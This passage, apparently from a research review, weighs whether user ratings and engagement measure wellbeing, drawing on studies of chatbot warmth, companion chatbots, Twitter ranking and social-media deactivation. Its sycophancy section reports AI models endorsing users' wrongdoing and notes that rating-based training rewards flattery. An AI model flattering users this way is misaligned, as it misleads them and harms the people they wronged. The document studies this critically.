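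Those people rated the chatbot about a point higher before they knew the outcome than they did afterward, because they had believed a false statement about the television. They hadn't misjudged how they would feel about a television without 8K. They were also shopping to meet requirements that the researchers had given them, and never had to live with what they bought.

Hindsight training can correct for people's mistaken preferences only if the simulation predicts how much they will enjoy what they choose. For example, a woman may insist on an 8K television and then sit too far from the screen to see the difference. A simulation that checks only whether the television meets her requirement will count the purchase as a success, even though she has wasted her money.

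### Can AI systems predict what people will feel?

Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, found that language models rate emotional material much as people do. Predicting how satisfied a particular person is seems to be harder. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested four models on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models reproduced the usual links between life satisfaction and factors such as income, education and health, but they predicted less accurately than ordinary statistical methods and understated the differences between countries.

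Newer models may do better, but neither result shows whether a model can predict a woman's feelings better than she can. To test that, researchers would have to add a model's forecasts to an experiment like the one with Texas voters.

People also make poor forecasts about AI itself. For *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 600 people read a detailed description of a simple task and predicted how much time and effort it would take them alone and with help, either from AI or from another person. A partly different group did the task. People overestimated how much AI would help, and the error was most likely in the forecast itself, since they knew what the task involved. Someone who makes this mistake may give a chatbot a task she could have done about as quickly herself, and a developer who counts how often people use the chatbot will take her use of it as a sign that it was useful.

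### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Most ratings used in training cover a single conversation, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks. They made five versions of one Llama model by adding or subtracting a pattern of numbers in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, professed feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or British politics.

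Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation to rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking each week how sad people felt when conversations ended, and at the end of the month how much they intended to seek AI companionship in future.

In the first session, people found the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people were tiring of the warm versions and coming to like the cold ones. But over the month, users of the warm versions averaged 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and afterwards they were about 6 points keener on AI companionship. People preferred a moderately warm chatbot to the warmest one.

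The warm versions lifted people's moods slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, users of the warm versions scored no better than users of the cold versions on measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. People who had talked about personal matters liked their chatbot more at first than those who had talked about politics, but finished the month in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations).

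For 23 per cent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 100 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about 4 more would show this pattern. Some of the 23 per cent may be noise, because 14 per cent showed the opposite pattern, and random variation in ratings would produce both.

This is weaker evidence of wanting without liking than the experiments on rats. After four weeks, people still found the warm versions slightly more engaging. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad to lose something they enjoyed. When offered extra time to say goodbye, 44 per cent accepted, but users of the warm versions were on average no more likely to accept than users of the cold ones. Participants talked to the chatbot on a schedule, so the trial can't show whether they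 would have kept coming back to one they no longer enjoyed.

It also does not show that users forecast badly. A user who rates her first conversation highly is reporting that she enjoyed it, and may have no opinion about the twentieth. The developer makes the forecast by treating her rating as a guide to what she will like after a month of daily use.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Flattery also earns good ratings immediately. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people giving advice, and found that the models endorsed what users had done or meant to do 49 per cent more often. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum members had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with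 the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or challenged them. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the chatbot took their side.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
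| Willingness to make amends | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.61 |

The other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute, had similar results. In one, people who thought the advice came from AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

Training a chatbot on quality ratings like these trains it to flatter. Cheng and colleagues didn't follow the users to see whether their friendships suffered, so the study doesn't show whether they will come to regret the advice. Some of the harm also falls on the friend who never gets an apology. The user may be quite content with that, in which case a developer would have to ask the friend, because asking the user again in six months wouldn't reveal the harm.

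Missing information probably also plays a part. Users often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and its answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user who knew the chatbot would have taken her friend's side just as readily might have rated it lower. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. So part of the difference between the flattering and challenging chatbots may come from the challenging one making people doubt themselves, rather than from flattery making them more certain.

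### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of use. People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Like the Chicago commuters who expected to prefer silence, some lonely people may therefore avoid a conversation that would make them feel better.

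This contradicts the British trial less than it seems to. Kirk and colleagues mostly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and their participants were a cross-section of adults, many of whom were presumably not lonely at the start. A chatbot could also relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a month. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of 981 people in which those who used a chatbot most each day were lonelier and socialised less. But the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

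How close people feel to a conversation partner also depends on what they believe about that partner. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 people. After an emotional exchange, participants felt closer to an AI than to a human, but only if they thought the AI was human. Someone who gave a high rating might take it back after learning the truth. Being better at predicting her own feelings would not have helped her, because she was misinformed about whom she was talking to.

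### What people click on and what they want to see

Social media companies have collected clicks for much longer than chatbot developers have collected ratings. In 2023, Twitter's program ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or staying on a post for at least two minutes. That February, for each of 806 American users, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the ten posts the program would have shown first and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one.

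On average, readers liked the posts the program chose very slightly more than the latest posts (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they liked the political posts it chose less than the political posts among the latest ones (by 0.18). The political posts it chose expressed much more anger and made readers angrier too. Yet Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform when the program ranked their feed.

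A bad forecast can't easily explain this, because people gave their opinion of each post after reading it. Weak self-control is a more plausible explanation, since it is hard to scroll past an insult. Some users may also have had a good reason to read posts they disliked, such as following what their opponents were saying. Some of the harm was to those opponents, because users thought worse of them after reading the posts the program chose.

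Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each user from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger than Twitter's ranking and made people happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it included fewer posts from the user's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. Asking people what they want may therefore correct for their lapses of self-control but do little for the people they dislike. However, with only about twenty posts to choose from, there may have been few civil posts from opponents to include. Users also answered just after reading the posts, so their answers don't show whether they were glad a week later to have seen them.

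### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Taking a platform away for several weeks is a more direct test of how it affects people. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run before the 2020 American election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A random 27 per cent of each group were offered $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay off for the first week. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, took part, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

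Before the experiment and again at the end, people reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. Leaving Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result no longer counted as statistically reliable after the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested. Averaged over both platforms, the change is as if about 4 people in 100 had moved from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook did about 22 per cent as much and leaving Instagram about 15 per cent. (The paper prints these two percentages in the opposite order.)

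The benefit was largest for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Fewer than 1% of the people they invited took part, and the weeks before a tense election may not be typical.

According to tracking data from some of the participants, people who left Facebook used its app 37 minutes less a day but their phones only 9 minutes less. Those who left Instagram shifted all the time they saved to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares using Facebook and Instagram with using other apps, and it doesn't show whether people would be better or worse off with far less scrolling.

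Everyone in the experiment had said they would leave for $25 a week, and until then about 90 per cent of them had used the platform on any given day. A researcher who inferred their preferences from that daily use would conclude that the platform was good for them, yet on average they felt slightly better without it. They knew the platform well, so a lack of information probably does not explain this. They may have wrongly expected to miss it, but the experiment did not test that, because it compared how people felt with and without the platform, not how they felt with how they had expected to feel. Others may have known that the platform made them miserable and used it anyway, in which case the payment gave them a reason to leave, as they already wanted to. Some were probably not making a mistake. A grandmother who keeps up with her family on Facebook may think that worth a little anxiety,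 and three questions about mood would not measure what she gained.
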